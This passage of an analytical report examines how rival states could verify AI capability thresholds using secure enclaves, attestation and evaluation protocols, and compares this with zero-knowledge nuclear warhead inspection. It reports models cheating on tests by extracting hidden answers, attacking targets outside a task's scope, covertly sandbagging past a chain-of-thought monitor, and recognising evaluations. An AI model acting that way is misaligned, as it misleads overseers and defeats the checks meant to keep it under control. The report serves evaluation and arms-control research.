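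Secret sharing could reduce the risk of theft. The states would split the weights and tasks so that no single enclave held a readable copy, and the three enclaves would calculate the score jointly. With a suitable scheme, an attacker would need to break two of them, which lowers the risk to 0.028 under the original assumptions. But this requires the secure multi-party computation described earlier, which is far slower than running the model in an enclave.

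### Guarding, sealing and inspecting the machine

Since interposers require physical access, the most direct remedy is to control who can reach the server. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users check whether a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only individual processors they know are in one. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes providing evidence of which data centre a protected virtual machine runs in, and *TEE Anchor* would have an organisation vouch for its machines. Rival states would need an organisation they both trust, or would have to guard the servers themselves.

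They would also have to make sure their data reach the machine they checked. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attacks that redirect a connection. A client can verify a genuine server and still encrypt its data for a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. In the invented case, the testing state could check a well-guarded machine in a neutral country and unknowingly send its tasks to the model's owner. Carrying the encrypted data to the site and loading them there would avoid this risk.

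Under joint custody, guards from both states would watch the server, and nobody could approach it alone. Custody would need to last only from the purchase of the hardware to the end of the evaluation, when the states could destroy the machine. It has to begin before anyone switches the server on, because a signing key extracted before custody began would still work. The two states could buy the parts together, choosing them at random from a dealer's stock, so that neither could prepare a particular server in advance.

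Joint custody would make interposer attacks much harder, even though an interposer takes only minutes to install. It would not stop software attacks over a network, so the machine should have no outside connection beyond what the agreed procedure needs. It also would not protect against a back door in every chip of a given model, though getting data out through a back door would be much harder without a connection. If the guarding is good enough, the enclave becomes a second line of defence, and the states could consider designs that need no shared trusted chip.

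Tamper-evident enclosures, such as sealed cases that show when someone has opened them, could replace some of the guards. If a seal were broken, the states would know to discard the score. This protects integrity, but the states would learn of a theft of weights only after it had happened. A case that erases the keys when its sensors detect an intrusion would protect secrecy as well. Banks already keep signing keys in small modules that do this. A rack of GPUs would be harder to enclose because it needs a lot of power and cooling. Both states would also have to trust the sensors.

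The states could also take some chips apart. If they buy 20 processors, dismantle 19 chosen at random and use the last one, a single altered processor has only a 5 per cent chance of ending up in the machine. If two or more are altered, at least one will be among those dismantled. But the trillion-parameter model mentioned earlier would need at least 25 GPUs. To keep the chance of using a single altered GPU at 5 per cent, the states would have to buy 500 and destroy 475.

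Dismantling a chip also works only if the inspectors know what it should contain. If the manufacturer put the same back door in every chip, comparing samples would not reveal it. Nor could inspectors tell whether the manufacturer had kept a copy of a chip's secret key, because copying a key leaves the chip unchanged.

An open hardware design would solve part of this problem. Both states could study the design and compare sampled chips with it. Each chip could then generate its own key in front of both delegations, who would certify the key jointly. This would remove the manufacturer from the root of trust. The states would still have to trust the factory or inspect its output, and an open design does not prevent physical attacks unless it also includes stronger memory encryption. Like the special-purpose verification chips mentioned earlier, open hardware would take years to develop, far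 too long for a dispute over a model that already exists.

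## GPT-6 Astra: what an attested score says about capability

Even if the hardware worked perfectly and two states could be certain that a signed score came from the agreed software running the agreed model, they would still have to decide whether the score showed the capability they meant to restrict. OpenAI had to make a similar decision, without any attestation, before it announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity on its own scale. The announcement is a useful test case because OpenAI named a defined level, published its evidence and delayed parts of the model's development and release.

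### How OpenAI reached its finding

The scale is part of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is at the Critical level if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human help, working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

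On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had said only that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. After more testing, OpenAI concluded that it had, and released most of the evidence on 3 September in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table compares Astra with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. The software developer Simon Willison reported the ExploitGym scores and Sol's ExploitBench score, and the rest come from the system card.

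| Test | Task | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws in various programs into attacks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
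| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

OpenAI's own experts also had Astra try to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. Adapting the attack to the public release took another 12 hours. Within 12 hours of starting on the operating system, Astra found a way to gain full control of it from an ordinary user account.

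The system card also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but these did not measure cyber capability. In one, AISI put Astra in simulated cyber tasks where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs, compared with 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Other language models simulated all the tools' replies, so the runs show what Astra would try, not whether the attacks would have worked. AISI also tested whether Astra would sabotage AI safety research, which it never did unprompted, and whether it could reason in ways that are hard to monitor. The outside scores for cyber capability came from Irregular, a security company that ran FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench.

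### What an attestation could have covered

An enclave could have run most of the benchmarks and signed the scores. FrontierCyber would have been harder to attest because it includes real devices, which would be outside the enclave. The experts' tests would have been harder still, because Astra had access to the web. An enclave could record every page the model read, but could not rule out that a human had put a hint on one of them.

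The finished attacks are easier to attest. An enclave could start a fresh copy of the browser, open the attack file and confirm that the attack works, without revealing its method. That would prove that OpenAI possessed a working attack, but not that Astra had found it alone.

No signature can verify the judgment that these results meet the definition of "Critical". The definition requires exploits in "many" systems. The experts tested one browser and one operating system, although Irregular also reported new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. The definition also requires the targets to be "hardened", and the evidence on this appears to conflict. OpenAI calls both of its targets hardened, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest FrontierCyber challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the improvement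 in the three easiest of its four difficulty groups.

Both accounts can be accurate, because the two teams may have meant different things by "hardened" and they tested under different conditions. OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 helper agents and search the web, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. A state that wanted a halt would quote OpenAI and one that opposed it would quote Irregular, and attesting both sets of results would not settle their disagreement.

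OpenAI presents its finding as a conclusion from all the evidence together, not as the output of a formula. States could avoid arguing over such a conclusion by defining the threshold as a score, as in the invented case. An attestation can then establish whether the model crossed the threshold, but not whether the threshold was set at the right score.

Evaluators call this construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what it claims to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define the capability precisely, explain why they chose each task, and acknowledge what the test leaves out. AISI notes that the simulated networks in its cyber tests have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that solves 62 tasks on undefended practice systems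 might therefore be caught within minutes at a well-run bank.

### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on it with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and costs:

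| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

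If two states had set a threshold of 80 per cent, Astra would have crossed it in every run with the Provider Adapter and in no run with the Standard harness. An enclave could have truthfully signed any of the twelve scores. The reports would contain different hashes for the two harnesses, so a careful reader could tell the harnesses apart, but neither report would show which was the right one. Higher spending doesn't explain the higher scores, because the runs that produced them cost less.

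In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference in harness is also easy to overlook. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness.

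ARC Prize uses the Standard harness because it suits a fair comparison between developers. For a threshold agreement, the higher score is the better guide to the danger, because a state that wants to use its model for cyberattacks will use whatever software gets the most out of it. Exceeding the threshold under one set of conditions is enough for a crossing claim, so Astra's 99.9 per cent would establish that it had crossed 80 per cent. Its 62.7 per cent would not establish that it had stayed below, because a model can score higher under other conditions.

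If a treaty fixes one harness for years, that harness may increasingly understate what new models can do, because developers design new models together with the software that runs them. But a state free to choose any harness could put part of the solution into it. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it write and run its own code, and treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools. The states would have to agree on which kinds of tools to allow and inspect each new harness for hints.

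### What counts as a solved task

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
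| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

METR considers none of these figures robust. If two states had set a threshold of 24 hours, Sol would have been below it under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative, based on the same runs. An attestation of the runs would not settle whether Sol had crossed the threshold, because nobody disputes what the model did.

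In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Cheating like this is plainly not the skill a programming test is meant to measure, but the case is less clear for a hacking test, since breaking into the scoring system takes some of the skill that the states want to restrict. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

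In the invented case, the grader checks only for the secret string, so it would pass a model that found the string somewhere in the harness. Under ExploitGym's stricter rule, the model must retrieve a secret string, and a second model must then confirm that the first used the intended flaw. This gives a cleaner measure, but it brings back the uncertainties of using a model as a judge.

How refusals are graded can also decide whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI gave Astra 60 questions about practical problems in making biological weapons, with an indicative threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63.3 per cent. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes, to get a cautious upper limit, the same answers scored 90 per cent. For some of its other biology tests, OpenAI used a version of the model trained not to refuse.

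Some tasks are faulty. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, were broken. If 30 of the 100 invented tasks were impossible, a model that solved 49 would miss the threshold despite solving 70 per cent of the working tasks. Mistakes can also help a model. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, each question had exactly one correct candidate, which the model was not supposed to know. Some early versions of the model worked this out from a setting whose name included the words "single true". A commitment to the test keeps such mistakes in it.

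### How a high score can mislead

OpenAI itself distrusts the best-known number in its announcement, Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench. The 41 flaws used in the benchmark are public, and Astra may have read about them in training. In one task OpenAI describes, Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it was given. An attestation would still have recorded a success, because Astra then recalled a different published flaw from the following year and used it to run its own code.

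OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. So contamination is a good reason to discount the 100 per cent score, but not to dismiss the finding that Astra is much more capable than Sol. Using flaws disclosed after the training data ended resembles the earlier rule that the testing state should write its tasks after the owner has committed to the weights. But no rival was watching OpenAI's test, and outsiders have only the company's word for how it selected the 20 flaws.

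The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of tasks. ExploitBench gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds, and the 99.2 per cent score on SRE-Bench allows four attempts. On CyScenarioBench, Astra solved nine of the ten challenges at least once, but its average success rate was 59 per cent. A model with a 20 per cent chance of solving each task has a 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup> = 67 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so in the invented case it would score about 20 with one attempt per task and about 67 with five.

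Counting the best attempt can make sense when an attacker can try repeatedly without being noticed, because one success is enough. If the defenders would respond after the first attempt, the attacker needs a high success rate. The states have to decide which kind of attack they are worried about, and the attestation has to include the number of attempts it covers.

A prover can also choose which tests to report. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with scores of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, both of which have important caveats elsewhere. Companies routinely advertise their best results, and the full system card shows the weaker ones. A state seeking a halt might publish only the attestations that support it, which would mislead even if every attestation were genuine.

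### How a low score can mislead

Astra's system card also claims that Astra has not reached the Critical level for biological and chemical weapons, or even the lower High level for AI self-improvement. These claims are harder to support than claims that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI writes that its evaluations give only a lower bound on capability, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or a different harness might bring out more.

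The length of the run alone can greatly change a model's score. AISI tested several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and the models kept making progress as their budgets rose to 100 million tokens. The invented evaluation allows one million tokens per task. Raising that to 100 million would multiply the compute needed for a zero-knowledge proof by at least 100, from 65 GPU-days to about 18 GPU-years at FlashProve's rate. A test that takes little compute to run and prove is therefore likely to favour the state that wants a low score.

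A model can also underperform on purpose. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. The same 16-point drop would take the invented model from 62 solved tasks to 46, below the threshold.

OpenAI then had another model check for sandbagging by reading Astra's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering. Sol had sandbagged as much as Astra on these questions, and the monitor caught it nearly every time, even when Sol was told to hide what it was doing. When Astra was given the same instructions, the monitor caught it on fewer than 11 per cent of the questions it had deliberately failed. On a set of programming tasks, the monitor never caught Astra. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not detect covert sandbagging reliably.

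Astra was following instructions, so these results show that it can sandbag covertly, but not that it does so on its own. That is somewhat reassuring for a company worried about its own model. It doesn't reassure a state checking another state's model, because the model's owner may be the one giving the instructions. The agreed harness would prevent the owner from adding an instruction to the prompt, but the owner could train the model to sandbag before committing to its weights.

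A model that recognises a test might behave differently in it even without being told to. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of its samples at extra-high reasoning effort and in 50.6 per cent at maximum effort. The earlier GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at extra-high effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

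Apollo was studying conduct, and a model that recognises a test won't necessarily score lower on capability. Most models probably still perform as well as they can. But a model must recognise tests to sandbag only in them, so this ability removes a safeguard. The invented tasks would be easy to recognise because they use practice systems and secret strings.

These percentages count only awareness that the model put into words. AISI found that, without writing down any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, though it warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's figure. As models become able to reason more without writing it down, a lack of written awareness becomes weaker evidence that they were unaware.

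### What the margin of error covers

The invented model solved 62 of 100 tasks. If the claim is only that it solved at least 50 of these particular tasks, there is no margin of error. The states presumably care about the much larger range of attacks that the tasks represent, and for that they need an interval. The Wilson formula, which OpenAI also uses for its sandbagging results, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

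where *p* is the share of tasks solved, *n* is the number of tasks, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. With *p* = 0.62 and *n* = 100, it gives an interval from 52 to 71 per cent. If the states repeated the whole procedure many times with new random tasks, about 95 per cent of such intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

The interval's lower end is only just above half. The model has to solve at least 60 tasks for the whole interval to lie above 50 per cent, and no more than 40 for it to lie below. Scores from 41 to 59 are inconclusive. If an attestation reveals only "at least 50", the verifier cannot tell an inconclusive score of 50 from a score of 90. The states could solve this by requiring a score of at least 60 for a crossing claim and at most 40 for a non-crossing claim, and agreeing beforehand what happens in between.

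The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. SRE-Bench's 262 programs are variants of only 19 originals, and a model that understands one variant will probably understand others of the same original. When tasks come in groups of *m* similar tasks whose results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of tasks is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ). If the 100 invented tasks came from 20 practice systems with five tasks each, and ρ were 0.5, they would count as only 33. The interval would run from about 45 to 76 per cent, and a score of 62 would no longer show that the model could solve more than half.

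Even a correct interval covers only random variation in the choice of tasks and in the model's answers. METR's usual interval for Sol, 5 to 40 hours, contains neither of METR's other two estimates. The choice of harness changed Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points, about four times the distance from 62 to either end of the first interval above. The interval also doesn't account for contamination, sandbagging or irrelevant tasks, and adding more tasks would narrow it without correcting these problems.

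### Fixing the rules before the run

The two states could avoid many of these disputes by agreeing on the rules before anyone knows how they will affect the result. They could register a protocol that fixes the harness, the token budget, the number of attempts, and the treatment of cheating, refusals and faulty tasks. The protocol should also name the model's configuration, because a state could otherwise attest a low score for a model that merely refused the tasks. Some of the cyber results in OpenAI's announcement, for example, came from the version of Astra available to approved security specialists, not the default version, which blocks more requests.

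Readers could then use the public log of runs proposed earlier to detect selective reporting, and unwelcome results would be harder to suppress. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on confidential information. If an enclave publishes the result automatically, neither side can block it.

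The log covers only runs in the agreed enclave. An owner who wants a low score can privately test the model on similar tasks, find the permitted settings under which it does worst, and propose those, and the log won't show the private tests. The verifier should therefore choose the settings when the owner claims the model did not cross the threshold, and the owner should choose them when claiming that it did.

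Fixed rules also conflict with good elicitation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may have to adjust the prompts between runs, and should document every change. The states could reconcile the two by splitting the work into two phases. The verifier's engineers would first try different prompts and tools on perhaps 30 practice tasks inside the enclave, seeing only the total score each time. They would then freeze the best version and use it once on the real tasks. Each practice score has 31 possible values and reveals at most five bits, so 40 attempts would reveal no more than 200 bits. But the engineers would have little to guide their changes, because they couldn't see the transcripts, which best show why a model failed.

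### Who chooses the tasks, and who may read them

Neither state would want the other to write the whole test. But if each contributed 50 of the 100 tasks and the two scores were added, either state could decide the result. An owner that wanted its model to cross the threshold could contribute 50 tasks it knew the model could solve, so a model that solves only 30 per cent of unfamiliar tasks would score about 50 + 15 = 65. A testing state that wanted to deny the crossing could contribute 50 impossible tasks, so a model that solves 62 per cent of ordinary tasks would score about 31 + 0 = 31.

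The states would do better to report the score on each half separately and compare the difficulty of the halves. They could run the same openly available models on both halves and have teams of human experts attempt a few tasks from each. If an open model solved 20 tasks in one half and none in the other, the halves would clearly differ in difficulty, and the states could reject the test before running the model in dispute. This would catch crude manipulation but miss tasks that are moderately hard for every model and have little to do with serious attacks.

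Somebody has to read a benchmark's tasks to judge their relevance. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets. The software's makers did not know about 21 of the 22 flaws, so OpenAI does not name the software. Breaking ten targets would be alarming if skilled people had tried for years without success, but would mean much less if a good student could do it in an afternoon. An outsider cannot tell which is the case, and a signed report of the same score would not help. South and colleagues made the same point about private benchmarks in general.

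The enclave can check that every hidden task is solvable and that a named open model fails on most of them, but these checks show only how difficult the tasks are. The doubter cannot judge whether success on the tasks would carry over to a power station or a bank without seeing them.

Opening a random sample of the tasks helps to reveal whether any were trivial. If OpenAI had committed to the 22 targets and let a rival's experts inspect five at random, and 11 were trivial, the chance that the sample contained at least one trivial target would be 98 per cent. If only three were trivial, it would be 56 per cent. But every opened task reveals an unrepaired flaw in real software, which a rival state might exploit. The two sides could delay the inspection until the makers had repaired the flaws, and the commitment would guarantee that the tasks had not changed in the meantime, but they could hardly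 delay a halt that long.

### Looking inside the model

A verifier that distrusts a low score may learn more from the model's internal calculations than from its answers. METR believes evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model is well behaved or has only learned to avoid detection. Developers do not want to give outsiders this access because it could expose trade secrets.

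*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a proposal at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, would move this kind of examination into an enclave. The evaluator would use a standard interface to run agreed analyses on the model's internal signals without seeing the raw weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. According to the proposal, ordinary testing cannot reliably detect suppressed capabilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer has not fully removed. The proposal offers three ways to divide trust between the parties.

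In the invented case, the verifier might compare the model's internal activity on tasks it fails with that on tasks it solves. If the correct solution appeared to be represented in the model's activity before it gave a wrong answer, the verifier would have reason to suspect sandbagging.

According to the proposal, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. After the physical attacks of 2025 and 2026, it is optimistic to call the enclaves ready for use between two rival states. The analysis would also release much more than a single bit, so the limits on leakage would need to be looser. The verifier would also have to know what suppressed ability looks like inside that particular model. An owner that trained its model to sandbag could also train it to look normal to any method of analysis the two states had agreed on in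 advance.

As a blunter test, the verifier could briefly train a copy of the model inside the enclave on practice tasks with solutions, then run the evaluation again. If the score jumped from 30 to 60 after so little training, the model probably had most of the skill already. A small improvement would be weaker evidence that the model lacked the skill, because the owner might have made the ability harder to recover, or the training might have been poor. The owner would also have to let a rival's engineers create a more dangerous version of its model and rely on the enclave to destroy it afterwards.

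## Zero-knowledge inspection of nuclear warheads

Researchers have worked on a similar problem in nuclear arms control since the 1990s. A state that agrees to dismantle warheads could hand over fakes and keep the real ones, so inspectors need to confirm that each object is genuine, but the state will not let them see inside. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian, 2017) distinguishes isotopic hoaxes from geometric ones. An isotopic hoax replaces a valuable material with a cheaper one, such as weapons-grade plutonium with reactor-grade. A geometric hoax contains the right materials in a useless form, such as rough slabs.

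Warhead design details could help other countries build weapons or show an enemy where a warhead is vulnerable. Many also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids disclosing these details, according to *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026).

Treaties have avoided the problem by counting missiles, submarines and bombers. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, allowed inspectors to take only simple neutron counts. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) explains that inspectors used these counts mainly to confirm that certain equipment contained *no* nuclear material.

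### Measuring behind an information barrier

The earlier approach was the information barrier, a layer of electronics or software between a detector and the inspector. The detector measures the object in full, but the inspector sees only a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail. If the agreed minimum were 2 kilograms of plutonium, an object with 4 kilograms would turn on the green light without revealing the exact amount.

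Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such measurements in the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002. Glaser, Barak and Goldston report in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that the tests covered only the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and limits on its isotopes (forms of an element with different atomic weights). The UK-Norway Initiative developed a gamma-ray detector with a built-in barrier.

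Both sides have to trust the inspection device. The host (the state that owns the warhead) needs to know that it won't leak secrets to the inspector. The inspector needs to know that the host hasn't rigged it to give a false pass, which is a risk because the device probably stays with the host between inspections. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026) that current methods cannot rule out undeclared circuits among a modern chip's millions of transistors. Other researchers have proposed using computers from the 1980s, which are simpler to inspect but still run software that both sides must check.

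Even with a perfect device, a test of a few agreed properties has another weakness, because a host who knows the passing values knows exactly which fakes will pass. Inspectors can instead compare each object with a reference warhead, or template, that they already believe to be genuine. This test is much harder to cheat, but it relies on a full measurement of the warhead, which is even more sensitive information than its plutonium mass.

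### Detectors that start with a hidden count

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to make this comparison. Their protocol never records the sensitive measurement, so nobody has to hide it afterwards.

It uses bubble detectors, tubes of gel containing tiny droplets. A neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. The tubes have no electronics, and they add up exposures, so the host can put bubbles in a tube before the inspection. An earlier paper, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, sets out the procedure, which in outline is:

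1. The two sides place the reference warhead and the test object in sealed containers.
2. They agree on a number, *N*<sub>max</sub>, which is the count a detector would record with nothing in the neutron beam.
3. The inspector chooses how to orient the containers and where to place the detectors.
4. The host knows the design, so it can work out how many neutrons will be counted behind the warhead at each position. It secretly preloads two detectors per position with the difference between that number and *N*<sub>max</sub>.
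5. The inspector decides which detector of each pair goes with which object.
6. Both objects receive the same neutron exposure, and the two sides count the bubbles.

If the objects match, every detector shows about *N*<sub>max</sub>. The inspector knew that number beforehand and so learns nothing about the design. Suppose *N*<sub>max</sub> is 100 and the fake differs from the real warhead at only one of two positions:

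| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden preload | 70 | 45 |
| Count added behind the real warhead | 30 | 55 |
| Total for the real warhead | 100 | 100 |
| Count added behind the fake | 40 | 55 |
| Total for the fake | 110 | 100 |

The host could try to hide the fake by preloading one detector at position 1 with 70 and the other with 60. If the inspector puts the detector with 60 behind the fake, both totals are 100. If she does the opposite, the real warhead gives 90 and the fake 110. The host therefore has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection in one round, but a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent, of escaping it through five rounds.

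Cheating could also expose the host's secrets. Scientific American's *Put Up Your Nukes* explains that a total other than *N*<sub>max</sub> may help the inspector work out the preload, and from that the warhead's signature. This risk deters fraud, but an honest host could suffer the same leak if someone misaligned a container. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) suggests letting the host check the detectors privately before the inspector reads them. To prevent the host from altering them, the two sides would first photograph the detectors and leave the film undeveloped, as a physical version of a cryptographic commitment.

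### Hiding information in the noise

Real neutron counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation of about the square root of the average. At *N*<sub>max</sub> = 100 the standard deviation is 10, so the fake's total of 110 could easily be due to chance. At *N*<sub>max</sub> = 1,000, the same fake would give about 1,100, and the excess of 100 would be about three times the standard deviation of 32.

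The preload has to vary as well. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 added behind the warhead would vary, and the totals would have a standard deviation of about 17. An inspector who saw many totals could infer the hidden 300 from their spread. So the host draws each preload at random around an average of 700. The variance of such counts equals their average, so the total has a variance of 700 + 300 = 1,000, whatever the warhead contains.

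Glaser and colleagues simulated an inspection of the British Test Object, a ball with rings of tungsten and other non-nuclear materials. In the fake, lead replaced the tungsten. They set the test to reject 5 per cent of genuine objects, which inspectors would then retest. With that setting, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99 per cent of the fakes. A later simulation also considered a fake that lacked only 543 grams of tungsten, 7 per cent of the total.

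### Experiments at Princeton

In 2016 a team at Princeton University and its plasma physics laboratory tested the method with real neutrons. A row of aluminium and steel cubes under a metal hood stood in for the warhead, and seven bubble detectors recorded the neutrons. The team repeated each measurement ten times, for a combined *N*<sub>max</sub> of 1,191. In the results below, the p-value is the probability that an identical object would, by chance, give a reading at least as far from flat as the one observed.

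| Test object | p-value |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.47 |
| Pattern reversed from left to right | Below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube added | Below 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10<sup>−16</sup> |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The last fake would fail a test with a 5 per cent limit but pass one with a 1 per cent limit, so detecting subtle changes requires more neutrons or repeated tests. The experiment used one orientation, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

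The team also calculated the risk that a host goes undetected when it presents nine fakes alongside one genuine reference, with a matching preload for each. The inspector's random choice has a one in ten chance of giving the only genuine preload to the reference, in which case every reading is flat. Otherwise at least one object has the wrong preload. If the test misses such a mismatch 10 per cent of the time, the host goes undetected with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A second round reduces this to about 0.04.

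The more serious weakness is that a fast-neutron radiograph shows shape and density but cannot by itself distinguish isotopes, so a well-chosen substitute material could pass, as Vavrek and colleagues point out. The Princeton researchers have proposed adding measurements at lower neutron energies.

### Physical encryption at MIT

*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, a 2016 paper by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed a method that does distinguish isotopes. Each isotope absorbs X-rays at particular energies. The X-rays that pass through the object strike an "encrypting foil", which contains some of the warhead's isotopes in amounts that only the host knows. Detectors measure only the radiation that the foil gives off.

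As a simplified example, suppose the object lets through half of the X-rays at one of these energies, and the foil would give a reading of 40 in the full beam. The detector then reads 20. It would also read 20 if the object let through a quarter of the X-rays and the foil's full reading were 80, so the inspector cannot infer what is in the object. But a matching object measured with the same foil must also give 20. Both sides can guard the foil so that nobody changes it between measurements.

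According to slides by Danagoulian, replacing weapons-grade plutonium with uranium-238 in simulations produced a difference of 107 standard deviations. Replacing it with lower-grade plutonium produced a difference of 14.6. Vavrek and colleagues then tested the method on stand-ins of depleted uranium plates between layers of plastic. In the fakes, lead replaced some or all of the uranium. The lead in the first fake they tested had almost the same mass per unit area as the uranium it replaced. The team made seven measurements on five objects and concluded that the method could tell real from fake with high confidence in a realistic time.

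The MIT method is not strictly zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees encrypted measurements instead of only a yes or no, so the number of measurements matters. In the version Fichtlscherer and colleagues analyse, each measurement reduces a cone of X-rays to one number. If half of the rays passed through at 80 per cent strength and half at 20 per cent, the result would be 50 per cent, the same as for a uniform object that let half of every ray through. With enough measurements from different positions, however, the team could reconstruct simple symmetrical objects. Their model leaves out the encrypting foil, so it does not show that the full method leaks information. It does support the MIT group's earlier suggestion to use a different foil for each orientation.

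Kowitt and colleagues have since replaced the digital electronics in a related neutron method with about 500 ordinary parts, such as resistors and single transistors, which are large enough to X-ray or take apart. Only 15 of them handle the raw signal. The circuit counts neutrons at an energy where uranium-235 absorbs them strongly, then at an energy where it does not, and the inspector compares the two counts as a ratio. The ratio was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium, measured with an encrypting foil in place, and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations.

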